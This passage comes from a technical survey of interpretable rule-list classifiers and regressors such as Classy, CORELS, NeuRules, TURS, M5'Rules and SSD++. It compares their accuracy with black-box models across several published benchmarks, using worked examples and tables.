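They then varied the 5% threshold between 0.1% and 25%. The lowest threshold gave the best compression on 13 of the 17 data sets and came within one percentage point of the best on the others, so larger pools didn't lead to overfitting by this measure. On the data set with the most classes, a lower threshold produced many more rules and a higher AUC, so the fixed 5% limited the result there and a user would want to lower it.

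The missing settings matter on noughts and crosses. Letham and colleagues made no errors after setting the expected number of tests per rule to three. The later Bayesian program classified 81% of the final boards correctly with its recommended settings, which assume an average of one test per rule. Classy classified 98% correctly with nine rules.

#### Classy's results

Proença and van Leeuwen compared Classy with RIPPER, FURIA, the tree programs CART and C5.0, and a support vector machine, which is a black-box model. Eight of their data sets have between 3 and 18 classes. The table gives the accuracy and number of rules for five of these, with each leaf of a C5.0 tree counted as a rule.

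| Data set | Cases | Classes | Classy | RIPPER | C5.0 | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 5,000 | 3 | 75%, 25 rules | 77%, 23 rules | 76%, 81 rules | 80% |
| Heart | 303 | 5 | 56%, 3 rules | 54%, 3 rules | 54%, 39 rules | 59% |
| LED digits | 3,200 | 10 | 74%, 20 rules | 72%, 19 rules | 75%, 28 rules | 76% |
| Handwritten digits | 10,992 | 10 | 92%, 78 rules | 95%, 107 rules | 96%, 266 rules | 98% |
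| Chess endgames | 28,056 | 18 | 50%, 195 rules | 52%, 418 rules | 78%, 2,874 rules | 93% |

On the first three datasets, all the methods perform similarly and Classy's lists are short. On the chess data, Classy classifies half of the cases correctly and the support vector machine 93%. If-then rules can do much better than 50%, but C5.0 needs nearly 3,000 of them to do so, too many for anyone to read. Few conditions of at most four tests describe a useful group of chess positions, so short lists work poorly on this problem.

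Classy's results look best on AUC, averaged over the classes and weighted by class size. On the eight data sets with several classes, its average rank among the six methods was 2.6, behind only the support vector machine at 1.5. C5.0 had 3.4, CART 3.8, FURIA 4.6 and RIPPER 5.1. On the nine data sets with two classes, where the comparison also included the Bayesian program, Classy came fifth of seven. AUC favours Classy over RIPPER and FURIA because it rewards good probabilities, which those two are not designed to produce. With so few data sets, Classy beat only RIPPER by a statistically significant margin in the full comparison of multi-class AUCs.

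Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy within each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. By this measure, Classy's average rank was 4.1, the same as CART and C5.0 and behind FURIA's 3.2. On the heart data, which has five classes, Classy's balanced accuracy was 30%, compared with 20% for always predicting the same class. RIPPER got only 22% there, even though it starts with the rarest class.

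Proença and van Leeuwen tuned every method except Classy or used the settings its developers recommend. Classy needs no tuning, so this makes the comparison fair. It was up to ten times slower than the greedy programs, but every run finished within ten minutes.

### Classy and the neural lists on six data sets

NeuRules learns its cut points and the order of its rules by gradient descent. It gives each rule one score per class, so it handles more than two classes without modification. RL-Net does the same with fixed cut points. Xu and colleagues compared both with Classy on six data sets, allowing each method five rules per class.

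| Data set | Cases | Classes | NeuRules | RL-Net | Classy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,728 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Ecoli | 327 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Iris | 150 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Penguins | 333 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Satellite image | 6,435 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Yeast | 1,479 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| **Average of the six rows** | | | **0.83** | **0.75** | **0.74** |

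The numbers are F1 scores. The paper reports averages of 0.88, 0.82 and 0.78, which match the rows only without Yeast, the data set with the most classes and the lowest scores. Including Yeast does not change the ranking of the three methods, and NeuRules keeps its lead of about 0.1.

Most of NeuRules' lead over Classy comes from the satellite images. Without them, the averages are 0.83 for NeuRules, 0.80 for Classy and 0.76 for RL-Net. The images have 36 features, all numeric, which suits NeuRules because it learns its own cut points, while Classy had five fixed cut points per feature. Still, Classy's 0.43 on these images is surprisingly low, since it classified 92% of handwritten digits correctly from features cut in advance.

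The settings may be part of the reason. The version of Classy that Xu and colleagues used has three: the width of its search, the number of cut points and the maximum number of tests per rule. They chose all three on five other data sets, each with only two classes. The same applies to the settings of NeuRules and RL-Net, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well any of these methods could perform after tuning for several classes.

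Several of the remaining differences are small compared with the variation between test groups, which is about 0.03 on Car and 0.04 on Ecoli and Iris. Four of the six data sets have fewer than 1,500 cases. The lists are long for a human reader, since five rules per class allow 45 rules on Yeast. A November 2026 benchmark in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* is broader, with 42 data sets of up to 11 classes each.

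### Several classes without an order

Yang and van Leeuwen argue that the order of a rule list is its main weakness for readers, and that most rule sets have a hidden order too. Their example is about flight delays:

- If it is winter and snowing, the chance of a delay is 72%.
- If the flight leaves a large hub between 17:00 and 21:00, the chance is 35%.
- If the aircraft's previous flight was late and it has under 40 minutes on the ground, the chance is 68%.
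- Otherwise it is 15%.

A flight that leaves a large hub at 18:30 on 20 December in snow meets the first two conditions. A rule list would apply the first rule, and the decision sets of Lakkaraju and colleagues would apply whichever of the two did better in training. Either way, the rule that is not applied has an exception that is not printed with it.

Their program, TURS (Truly Unordered Rule Sets), joins the two rules with "or" and predicts the share of delays among all training flights that meet at least one condition. Suppose 500 flights met the first condition, of which 360 were late; 2,000 met the second, of which 700 were late; and 100 met both, of which 75 were late. Counting the overlap once gives 2,400 flights and 985 delays, so the prediction is 41%.

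This is a poor prediction, since 75% of the flights that meet both conditions were late. A rule list would have predicted 72%. The poor fit is deliberate. Yang and van Leeuwen prove that overlapping rules with very different probabilities cause an error that more data cannot remove. The program scores whole rule sets by description length, as Classy does with lists, so it tends to avoid such overlaps. For instance, it might add "not snowing" to the second rule. This makes the rule longer, but it states an exception that a list would have implied through its order.

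If the learning works as intended, overlapping rules give similar probabilities, and any one of them roughly explains the prediction. Readers can then interpret each rule without considering the rules above it. But they cannot compute the exact prediction for an overlap, just as the 41% cannot be calculated from 72% and 35%. Ten rules can overlap in up to 1,013 combinations, but the printed set gives probabilities only for the ten rules and the default.

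Each rule in TURS gives a probability for every class, so the method doesn't need a separate run for each class. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022), which introduced TURS, reports only one earlier program that learned rule lists with probabilities for several classes, and none that learned such rule sets. The paper on the 2024 version reports that it produces simpler models than other rule learners, with competitive accuracy.

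The table shows how the methods treat a case that fits several rules with different outcomes.

| Method | What decides the case | What the reader needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Classy, NeuRules, RL-Net | the first rule that fits | that rule and the conditions above it |
| RIPPER | the first class with a rule that fits | that rule and all the rules for earlier classes |
| CN2 (unordered), FURIA | a weighted combination of the rules that fit | every rule that fits, with its weight |
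| Lakkaraju and colleagues | the fitting rule that did best in training | every rule that fits, and the ranking |
| TURS | the class shares in the combined group | every rule that fits, and the combined figures |

Other methods drop the order and add up points instead. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, each rule adds or subtracts points for every class, and the class with the highest total wins. The 2025 method that generates rules while it optimises works similarly. Rules in such models have no hidden exceptions, because each one contributes the same points whenever it applies. But no single rule can be taken as the reason for a prediction. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* includes a worked example about a person's income that uses more than 30 rules, most of which contribute very little. With five classes, a reader checking such a prediction would have to compare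 five totals.

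## Predicting a number instead of a class

A rule can also predict a number, such as a price or a repair time. As before, the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. In the simplest version, each rule predicts the mean outcome of the training cases it captures. The mean is the single number that minimizes the sum of squared differences between prediction and outcome, the usual measure of error.

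Suppose six machines took 10, 12, 11, 30, 34 and 32 hours to repair, and the condition "old" fits only the last three.

| List | Predictions | Squared errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| default only | 21.5 for every machine | 132.25, 90.25, 110.25, 72.25, 156.25, 110.25 | 671.5 |
| if old, then 32, else 11 | 11, 11, 11, 32, 32, 32 | 1, 1, 0, 4, 4, 0 | 10 |

Squaring gives large errors a lot of weight. If the last repair had taken 320 hours instead of 32, the rule would predict 128 hours for every old machine, which is far from all three repair times.

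### How much of exact search survives

An exact program could minimise the mean squared error plus a penalty λ for each rule. As with classes, it only has to search over the conditions and their order.

Later rules still cannot reduce the error of a prefix. If the first rule captures the repairs of 12, 11 and 30 hours, it predicts 17.7 and has a squared error of 228.7. Every list that starts with this rule has at least that much error, so the search can discard them all once it has found the list with an error of 10. The search can also still keep only the best order of the same conditions. The bound for identical cases still holds too. If two machines have the same features and took 30 and 34 hours, any list has a squared error of at least 8 on them.

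The support bound is the weak point. For classes, it relies on each captured case adding at most one error. A squared error has no such fixed maximum, and a rule for a single machine that took 1,000 hours could be worth a very large penalty. But the training data do set a maximum, because a mean always lies between the smallest and the largest outcome. Heredia Galleguillos, Chumpitaz-Flores and Hua (2025), in *RS-ORT*, rely on this fact in their search for optimal regression trees, which are decision trees that predict numbers. With N training cases, each rule in the best list must therefore capture at least

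λ × N / (largest outcome − smallest outcome)²

cases. This can be too loose to help. Take 1,000 cases with outcomes from 0 to 100 and a variance of 400, and let λ be 4, which is 1% of the empty list's error. The bound then requires each rule to capture at least 0.4 cases, which excludes nothing. With two equally common classes, a λ of 1% of the empty list's error requires five cases. A program for numbers therefore often can't drop rare conditions from its pool without risking the loss of the best list.

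### What optimal regression trees add

A rule list is a one-sided tree, so work on optimal regression trees shows what an exact search for lists could look like. *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022) minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty for each leaf. Zhang, Xin and colleagues consider this much harder than the same task for classification trees, because the number of misclassified points is always a whole number, which gives natural lower bounds that squared error lacks.

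Heredia Galleguillos and colleagues instead blame the size of the search space, which they say grows with the number of distinct outcomes. Their own formula for counting possible trees contradicts this, because it uses only the numbers of cases, features and levels. For 1,030 samples of concrete with eight features, it gives up to 139 billion trees of depth two. Predicting a number instead of a class doesn't change how many candidates there are, but it does change how many of them the bounds can rule out.

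Zhang and colleagues' main new bound ignores the features. It is the smallest error achievable by grouping the remaining cases freely, with similar outcomes together. No tree can do better, and a fast algorithm finds the best grouping because the outcomes lie on a line. For the six repairs, the smallest possible squared error is 671.5 with one group, 10 with two and 4 with three.

The same argument holds for lists, since a list of K rules sorts the cases into K + 1 groups. Suppose each rule adds a penalty equal to 10 points of squared error. Then the lowest possible totals of error and penalty are 671.5 with no rules, 20 with one and 24 with two, and longer lists have at least 30 in penalties alone. The list "if old, then 32, else 11" has a total of 20, so it is optimal whatever other features the data contain. Real features rarely separate the outcomes this well, which makes the bound looser.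 Zhang and colleagues tighten it by requiring cases with identical features to stay in the same group.

Their program often finds the optimal tree in seconds, but it needs yes-no features. Heredia Galleguillos and colleagues' program searches numeric thresholds directly and handled two million cases in four hours. They call the resulting tree globally optimal but also report optimality gaps of up to 0.1, which guarantee only that the tree is close to the optimum. Neither paper tests rule lists.

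### M5'Rules: a formula in each rule

A rule list that predicts a single number for each rule can only predict in steps. If the outcome rises linearly with one feature, a list that divides the cases into ten equal groups has a typical error of a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation, while one linear formula has no error. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2010) note that single numbers are easy to interpret but less accurate, while formulas are more accurate but harder to interpret.

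Holmes, Hall and Frank (1999), in *Generating Rule Sets from Model Trees*, chose formulas. Their program, M5'Rules, builds a *model tree*, which has a linear formula at each leaf, and works as follows:

1. Grow a tree on the remaining cases, choosing splits that make the outcomes within each branch as similar as possible.
2. Fit a linear formula at every node, and prune the tree from the leaves up as long as the expected error falls.
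3. Turn the best leaf into a rule, for example the leaf with the most cases, and discard the rest of the tree.
4. Remove the cases that the rule captures, and start again with a new tree.

Building a whole tree for one rule avoids pruning the rule before the program has divided up the other cases, though the extra work seems wasteful.

One of the paper's examples predicts how long a machine takes to count 20 bolts:

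- if Time ≤ 32.2 and Total > 15, then 5.26 + 0.465 × Time
- else if Time ≤ 23.2, then 2 × Time
- else 76 − 0.214 × Run + 0.914 × Time

"Total" is evidently the number of bolts counted in a run. The second rule fits its 12 cases perfectly, as one would expect if ten bolts were counted in each of those runs. In the original tree, the leaf with this formula also needs a test on Total, but the list can omit that test because the first rule has already captured the larger runs in that range.

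Holmes and colleagues compared the program with the full model tree on 30 data sets of 52 to 2,178 cases. When the program always took the leaf with the most cases, its list was significantly less accurate than the tree on only one data set. The list had fewer rules than the tree had leaves on ten data sets and the same number on the rest. The program was more accurate than Cubist, a commercial program that also learns rules with formulas, on 11 data sets and less accurate on nine, and it produced fewer rules on 22.

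Some of these lists are so short that they contain only one rule. On breast tumour data, M5'Rules needed 1.06 rules on average, so it nearly always used one linear formula for everybody. It was still more accurate than Cubist, which used 22 rules, but this result reflects the data more than it reflects rule lists.

### Turning numbers into positive and negative cases

The scores that CN2 and RIPPER use need positive and negative cases. An early solution was to cut the outcome into ranges and treat each range as a class. The drawback is that the user must choose the number of classes in advance. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2011), in *Heuristic Rule-Based Regression via Dynamic Reduction to Classification*, redraw the boundary for every candidate rule. A case is positive if its outcome y is close to the rule's prediction:

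|y − prediction| ≤ f × (standard deviation of the outcomes the rule captures)

All other cases are negative, so the program can use ordinary classification scores. The factor f is 0.95, 1 or 1.05. The program adds rules until they cover at least 90% of the cases.

Because the boundary shrinks with the rule's own spread, the score can favour the worse rule. Suppose one candidate rule for the six repairs captures 12, 30, 34 and 32 hours. It predicts 27, and with f = 0.95 its boundary is about 8 hours, so three of its four cases are positive. Its correlation score, the measure that worked best in the paper, is 0.71. The rule "old" captures only 30, 34 and 32 and predicts 32, but its boundary is about 1.5 hours, so only the repair of exactly 32 hours is positive and the score is 0.45. Yet the list with the first rule has a squared error of 308.5, against 10 for the list with "old". This should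 matter less in larger groups, but the example shows that the score does not measure squared error directly.

The table gives average results on 16 data sets. The relative error is a model's typical error divided by the typical error from always predicting the mean, so lower is better.

| Method | Relative error | Rules | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5'Rules with formulas | 0.604 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Linear regression | 0.651 | – | – |
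| Moving boundary, 50 lists combined | 0.658 | 466 | 1,147 |
| Moving boundary, one list | 0.726 | 10.1 | 24.6 |
| M5'Rules with single numbers | 0.773 | 6.2 | 14.9 |
| Fixed classes, best version | 0.844 | 28.1 | 84.0 |

The moving boundary clearly beats fixed classes. Its lead over M5'Rules with single numbers is less certain, because its error of 0.726 is the best of 12 settings tried on the same data sets, and the other 11 scored between 0.752 and 0.796. A single list is also less accurate than plain linear regression. Replacing the single numbers with formulas lowers the error of M5'Rules from 0.773 to 0.604, so much of the weakness comes from predicting single numbers rather than from the if-then form.

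### Subgroup lists: a mean and a spread

Proença, Grünwald and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering outstanding subgroup lists for numeric targets using MDL*, give each rule both a mean and a standard deviation. A simplified example in a longer follow-up, Proença, Grünwald and colleagues (2021), in *Robust subgroup discovery*, describes the prices of 197 cars:

| Condition | Cars | Mean price ($1,000) | Standard deviation |
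|---|---|---|---|
| heavy, and at most 8 km per litre in town | 11 | 35 | 8 |
| else petrol, and at least 13 km per litre | 45 | 7 | 1 |
| else light, with a short wheelbase | 35 | 9 | 1 |
| else medium length, and 13–15 km per litre | 27 | 10 | 2 |
| else medium peak engine speed | 49 | 16 | 3 |
| else medium engine size | 12 | 26 | 7 |
| else | 18 | 13 | 8 |

The figures in the last row describe all 197 cars, not the 18 that are left. In a *subgroup list*, the default rule always gives the overall mean and spread, and each other rule describes a group whose mean or spread differs from those.

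The program, SSD++, scores a list by minimum description length, as Classy does for classes. Adding a first rule that captures n cases, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, saves roughly

n × D − log₂ n − L

bits, where L is the number of bits needed to write down the rule, and

D = log₂(σ₀/σ) + 0.72 × [(σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/σ₀² − 1]

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the overall mean and standard deviation. D measures how far the group's distribution is from the overall one, in bits per case. For the heavy cars, D is about 5.5, all of it due to their high mean. For the economical petrol cars it is 2.7, mostly because their prices are so similar. If their standard deviation were 8 instead of 1, D would be only 0.4.

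Like Classy, SSD++ picks the rule with the largest saving per captured case. This fits the order of the first two rules, because the petrol cars save more bits in total (about 121 against 60, before subtracting the other two terms) but the heavy cars save more per car.

#### Describing is not predicting

Proença and colleagues built subgroup lists to find unusual groups. For the six repairs, a subgroup list with the single rule "old" would predict 32 hours for old machines and the overall mean, 21.5 hours, for the other repairs, which took 10 to 12 hours. Its total squared error is 340.75, compared with 10 for an ordinary list that predicts 11 hours for the other repairs. A subgroup list would need a second rule to describe the quick repairs.

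The formula in the 2020 paper shows the difference. The score of a predictive list has another term of the same kind for the cases left to the default, so a good rule must also leave behind cases whose outcomes are similar to one another. The two aims nearly coincide when a rule captures a small fraction of the cases, because the rest then look like the whole data set.

SSD++ had the best score, the sum of n × D over the rules, on 12 of 16 data sets in the 2020 experiments and on all 15 with a single numeric outcome in the 2021 experiments. Proença and colleagues expected SSD++ to win because the rival programs used only means, while this score is also higher when the spread is small. They left out programs such as CART and RIPPER because those aim at prediction, so the experiments don't show how accurate the lists would be as predictors.

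The lists can also be long. One for house data has 269 rules, and one for 18,550 hotel bookings has 260. The fourth rule in the hotel list captures 20 bookings, made nine days ahead on average, with a standard deviation close to zero. A new booking that matched this rule but was made 12 days ahead would be treated as almost impossible. In the 2021 tests on held-out data, such rules sometimes made the loss infinite. Proença and colleagues accept this in a list meant to describe data because it affected only one or two rules per list, but it would be a serious fault in a list used for forecasting.

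### Why there are few such methods

Holmes and colleagues called the literature on rules for numeric prediction "light" in 1999. Janssen and Fürnkranz made the same complaint in 2011 and added that good scores for such rules are rare and hard to define. Judging by the accuracy figures above, the literature may also be small because lists of single numbers are less accurate than linear regression, while lists of formulas lose some of the simplicity that makes rule lists attractive.

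Many rule learners that predict numbers therefore add up overlapping rules instead of stopping at the first match. The well-known RuleFit, for example, multiplies each rule by a weight and adds linear terms. *Causal rule ensemble approach for multi-arm data* (2025) builds on RuleFit to study several treatments at once. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) covers yes-no, numeric and time-to-event outcomes and uses RuleFit as its benchmark.

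There is theory for ordered rule lists that predict numbers, but programs to learn them are lacking. *Robust rules for prediction and description*, Manuel Proenca's 2021 doctoral thesis, extends the MDL score for predictive rule lists to numeric outcomes. However, Classy handles only classes, and its greedy search would need changes to find good lists for numbers.

Xu and colleagues name regression as future work for NeuRules. They also plan to use the list for conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to build a range that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. Part of the change to regression looks easy, since each rule's class scores could become a single number and training could minimise squared error. But NeuRules averages over several rules during training. An equal mixture of rules that predict 11 and 32 hours gives 21.5, which neither rule predicts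 in the finished list, so the trained model could look more accurate than that list.

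## How accurate rule lists are beside black-box models

Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop CORELS and the Bayesian list programs, has made the best-known case that rule lists give up little accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Her claim covers structured, properly prepared data with features that are meaningful by themselves, such as age or number of prior offences. For such data, she writes, there is often no significant difference between neural networks, boosted trees or random forests and much simpler classifiers, including logistic regression and decision lists. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (2023), which presents a rule learner called RRL, disagrees, stating that single trees, rule lists and rule sets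 have difficulty matching a random forest.

### Ties with COMPAS and other models

Angelino and colleagues divided 6,907 records from Broward County into ten groups of about 690 people and tested CORELS on each group after training it on the other nine. Its rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Always predicting "no new charge" would be right about 54% of the time. The half-point difference between the lists and COMPAS amounts to three or four people per group, and chance alone makes accuracy vary by about 1.8 points between groups of this size, so the two are tied.

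A rule list that is as accurate as COMPAS is only weak evidence that rule lists can match complex models. COMPAS is a black box because the company keeps it secret. According to Rudin, experts designed it without a standard machine learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the company published it.

Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with eight other learning programs, including random forests, support vector machines and AdaBoost, which combines many small classifiers. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy on the Florida data. But they ran most of the other programs with default settings and gave them the same 13 yes-no features from which CORELS built its conditions, so the random forest received age only as one of five ranges. The result shows that a list of three or four rules predicts about as accurately as a random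 forest from those 13 features, but finer data might have made the forest more accurate.

On police stops, the CORELS lists flagged well under 25% of stops and found at least 40% of the weapons. The three-number point score mentioned earlier, which Goel and colleagues had derived from a regression with 7,705 variables, found less than 25% of the weapons with a cut-off of 2 or more. With a cut-off of 1, it had to flag over 30% of stops to find about as many weapons as the best CORELS list. The comparison left out the full regression, so CORELS beat only another simple model here. On a smaller set of stops, logistic regression, support vector machines and AdaBoost found a larger share of the weapons than CORELS but raised more false alarms.

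Rudin adds a case from her own work. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts credit default and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models did as well as the black boxes. The interpretable entry that won a prize was an additive model, which sums a contribution from each feature, so the result supports simple models in general, not rule lists in particular.

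The other case is a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data produced larger gains. Rudin concludes that interpretability can raise accuracy, and that comparisons on fixed data sets don't show this. Corrected data would help a black box too, though in this project the most accurate predictors were sparse models with meaningful features.

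### Why noise shrinks the gap

Rudin also argues that if a data set has a large Rashomon set, meaning a set of models that are nearly equally good, at least one of them is probably simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) formalizes the argument and gives assumptions under which one can prove that an accurate simple model exists before looking for it.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that models with nearly equal accuracy are so common because many outcomes are noisy. For example, whether someone faces a new charge within two years depends partly on events that no record contains, such as finding a job.

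Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Suppose each outcome in the data flips with probability ρ, independently of everything else. A model that was wrong in a share e of cases is now wrong in a share

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e

of them. Take a black box that is wrong 10% of the time and a rule list that is wrong 20% of the time.

| Share of outcomes flipped | Black box wrong | Rule list wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
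| 0% | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 20% | 26% | 32% | 6 points |
| 40% | 42% | 44% | 2 points |

The black-box model has lost most of its accuracy lead over the rule list, although the list has not become more accurate. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that real data sets have between 8% and 38.5% noise in their outcomes.

Their own argument starts from the fact that noise raises the variance of a model's errors. For the black box in the table, 20% noise raises it from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19. Accuracy on the training data then becomes a poorer guide to accuracy on new cases. An analyst who checks models on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler family of models, in which a larger share of the models is close to the best.

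Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real data sets and found that trees of a fixed depth overfitted more and that cross-validation chose shallower trees. On 19 data sets, they also found that simpler model families had a larger share of near-best models. Their evidence and proofs, which cover trees and a form of linear regression, support the general idea that noise favours small models, but don't show that a rule list will be among the good ones.

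### Ten rules on 22 data sets

Xu and colleagues compared NeuRules with other rule learners on 22 two-class data sets, allowing each method ten rules. They scored each method by weighted F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores weighted by class size. The table shows the methods that produce lists.

| Method | Average F1 | Data sets not finished in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| NeuRules | 0.79 | 0 |
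| RL-Net | 0.77 | 0 |
| Classy | 0.76 | 0 |
| Greedy list | 0.75 | 0 |
| RIPPER | 0.73 | 0 |
| Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists | 0.73 | 4 |
| CORELS | 0.63 | 7 |

The paper's text mentions six data sets on which CORELS did not finish, but the results show seven. The printed averages match the individual scores only without TuanDromd, a malware data set. Including it lowers the CORELS average to 0.59.

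Some of the scores appear to come from failed runs. On TuanDromd, where 80% of the cases are positive, CORELS has an accuracy of 20% and an F1 of 0.07, exactly the scores of a classifier that puts every case in the rarer class. Its scores on a data set of phishing websites also match those of such a classifier. A CORELS list from a completed search cannot do this, because on the training data it is never less accurate than the empty list, which always predicts the more common class. Either the searches ended too early or there was an error in the software.

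Xu and colleagues stopped each CORELS search after 10,000 steps and allowed up to five tests per condition. TuanDromd has 241 yes-no features, and there are about 6.5 billion ways to pick five of them, so the search may have covered only a tiny part of the possible conditions. Xu and colleagues also varied the length penalty on six data sets and found that the scores barely changed between 0 and 0.03. They take this as a sign of stable performance, but searches that end at the 10,000-step cap would give the same result.

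CORELS put every case in one class on three data sets. On the other 12 that it finished, its F1 averages 0.69, against 0.75 for NeuRules. RIPPER has one such failure, with an F1 of 0.03 on a data set where only 13% of cases are positive. Without that data set, RIPPER's average would rise from 0.73 to 0.77, level with RL-Net.

The comparison cannot show how much accuracy a rule list loses relative to a black-box model. One caption lists the boosted-tree program XGBoost among the competitors, but the results don't include it. The choice of learner can matter more than the number of rules, because Classy needed about 30 rules to match the performance of NeuRules with ten.

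### A benchmark with black-box models

*What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, by Javier Fumanal-Idocin and Javier Andreu-Perez (24 November 2026), presents FLARE, which adds up points from many rules. It compares FLARE with other classifiers, including black-box models, on two public collections.

The first, OpenML-CC18, supplied 42 data sets with 500 to 67,557 cases. Twenty-eight have two classes, and 14 have 3 to 11. The researchers ran five-fold cross-validation three times on each data set and measured macro-F1, which counts every class equally. On each fold, tuning for each method stopped after 30 settings or one hour, whichever came first.

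The second collection, TabArena, has 38 classification tasks with up to 100,000 training cases. Its score for the 30 two-class tasks is the AUC. Here the researchers ran the rule learners with default settings and took most of the black-box results from TabArena.

| Method | Macro-F1, CC18 | AUC, TabArena |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 78.8 | 0.850 |
| EBM (additive curves) | 77.9 | 0.844 |
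| Random forest | 77.8 | 0.828 |
| FLARE | 77.7 | 0.825 |
| FLARE, small version | 74.0 | 0.794 |
| Logistic regression | 73.7 | 0.817 |
| CART (one tree) | 73.5 | 0.668 |
| Classy | 68.6 | 0.654 (classes only) |
| RIPPER | 66.6 | 0.654 (classes only) |
| RL-Net | 65.9 | 0.692 |
| CORELS | 65.9 (34 of 42 data sets) | 0.613 (classes only) |
| NeuRules | 65.8 (41 of 42 data sets) | 0.739 |

On CC18, the best list learner is about ten points behind CatBoost, nine behind a random forest, and five behind both logistic regression and a single decision tree. EBM, which adds up a learned curve for each feature and some pairs of features, is as good as a random forest on CC18. These results fit Rudin's claim about interpretable models in general much better than they fit her inclusion of decision lists among such models.

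The averages for CORELS and NeuRules cover only the data sets they finished, but in the average ranks an unfinished data set counts as last place, 20th. On CC18, the average rank among the 20 methods is 16.6 for CORELS, 16.0 for RIPPER, 15.5 for NeuRules and 14.1 for Classy.

The AUC measures how well a model ranks cases by risk, but TabArena used only the predicted classes of Classy, RIPPER and CORELS, which can understate their performance. The AUC is then the average of the share of positives the model finds and the share of negatives it classifies correctly. A list that finds 40% of the positives and wrongly flags 10% of the negatives gets 0.65, however well its rules could separate high risks from low ones. Classy does estimate probabilities, and in its developers' own tests they gave it good AUCs on data with several classes. For NeuRules, TabArena did use the probabilities. It has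 the highest AUC of the lists but still scores below logistic regression.

### Handicaps in the CC18 comparison

The macro-F1 comparison also has features that lower the scores of rule lists without showing a limit of the if-then form.

Tuning could turn on class weights for CatBoost, the random forest, EBM, logistic regression and CART. These weights make errors on rare classes count for more. FLARE uses them by default. None of the list programs had this option. Suppose 100 of 1,000 machines break down, and a condition fits 150 machines, of which 60 break down. Without weights, a rule with this condition predicts no breakdown, because 90 of the 150 machines keep running. If each breakdown counts nine times as much, to balance the classes, the rule predicts a breakdown.

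| List | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no breakdown for all | 90% | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| if the condition fits, then breakdown, else no breakdown | 87% | 0.88 | 0.70 |

A program that minimises errors chooses the first list, because the rule would be wrong about 90 machines and right about 60. With class weights, a program would choose the second and gain 23 points of macro-F1. Both are rule lists, and only the objective differs. Class weights can't be the whole explanation, though, because RuleFit and FIGS, which adds up small trees, had no class-weight option either, and they scored 74.4 and 72.6.

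The versions of RIPPER and CORELS in the benchmark handle only two classes, which puts them at a further disadvantage on problems with more. The researchers trained one model per class and assigned each case to the class whose model gave a positive prediction. If several models did, or none did, they chose the most common class among the candidates. A rare class therefore loses every tie, which lowers macro-F1. Cohen's RIPPER avoids such ties by learning the classes in order, but the Python version in the benchmark doesn't.

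The CORELS searches also had a cap, of 100,000 steps. The benchmark therefore measures how good the lists found within the programs' limits are, and these may be worse than the best possible lists for these data sets.

### Why NeuRules ranks differently in the two studies

NeuRules has the best average in its developers' study but the lowest of the five list learners on CC18. This reversal is smaller than it sounds, because RIPPER, RL-Net, CORELS and NeuRules are within 0.8 points of one another on CC18, and NeuRules has a better average rank than the other three. Their averages in the developers' study also depend on the failed runs.

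The change of measure probably explains part of the rest. In the machine example, ignoring the rare class lowers weighted F1 by 3 points and macro-F1 by 23. NeuRules also penalises rules that capture less than a minimum share of the cases, which was 20% in the first study and between 5% and 30% in the benchmark. Any of these minimums makes it harder to learn a rule for a class with 3% of the cases.

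The data sets also differ, since those in the first study's main comparison all had two classes, while a third of the CC18 sets have more. NeuRules had between 5 and 30 rules on CC18, and a list of five rules and a default cannot predict all 11 classes in one of these data sets.

The rival methods also had better settings in the benchmark. The first study gave them five cut points per numeric feature and one group of settings for all 22 data sets, while the benchmark tuned the number of cuts and the other settings for each fold. NeuRules gained less from this tuning where training was slow. With default settings it took more than six minutes per fold on average, so an hour allows only about ten trials of that length. The benchmark also used an adapted version of the NeuRules code, which may behave differently from the original.

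### What it costs to let one rule decide

The results for CART show that the if-then form alone doesn't cause the gap. Every tree has an equivalent list, so a list with CART's score exists for each of these data sets. That list may be very long, because the tuning allowed trees up to 32 levels deep.

Length doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy, however. The small version of FLARE has 33 rules on average, with 1.4 tests each, and scored 74.0. A version with 18 rules scored 72.0, and FIGS scored 72.6 with 28.5 rules. Classy could use up to 40 rules and scored 68.6. FLARE and FIGS are about as short as a rule list, but they are not lists, because every rule that fits contributes to the prediction. Several experiments by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez help to show how much accuracy is lost when only the first matching rule decides.

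In one experiment, the rules that RL-Net had learned were used without their order, and a logistic regression gave each rule a weight for each class. Average macro-F1 rose from 63.5 to 66.6. It improved on 31 data sets and fell on none, counting differences of up to half a point as ties. Part of this gain may come from class weights, which the logistic regression used and RL-Net did not. Random rules of the same number and length scored only 52.5 when weighted the same way, so RL-Net's search had found useful rules.

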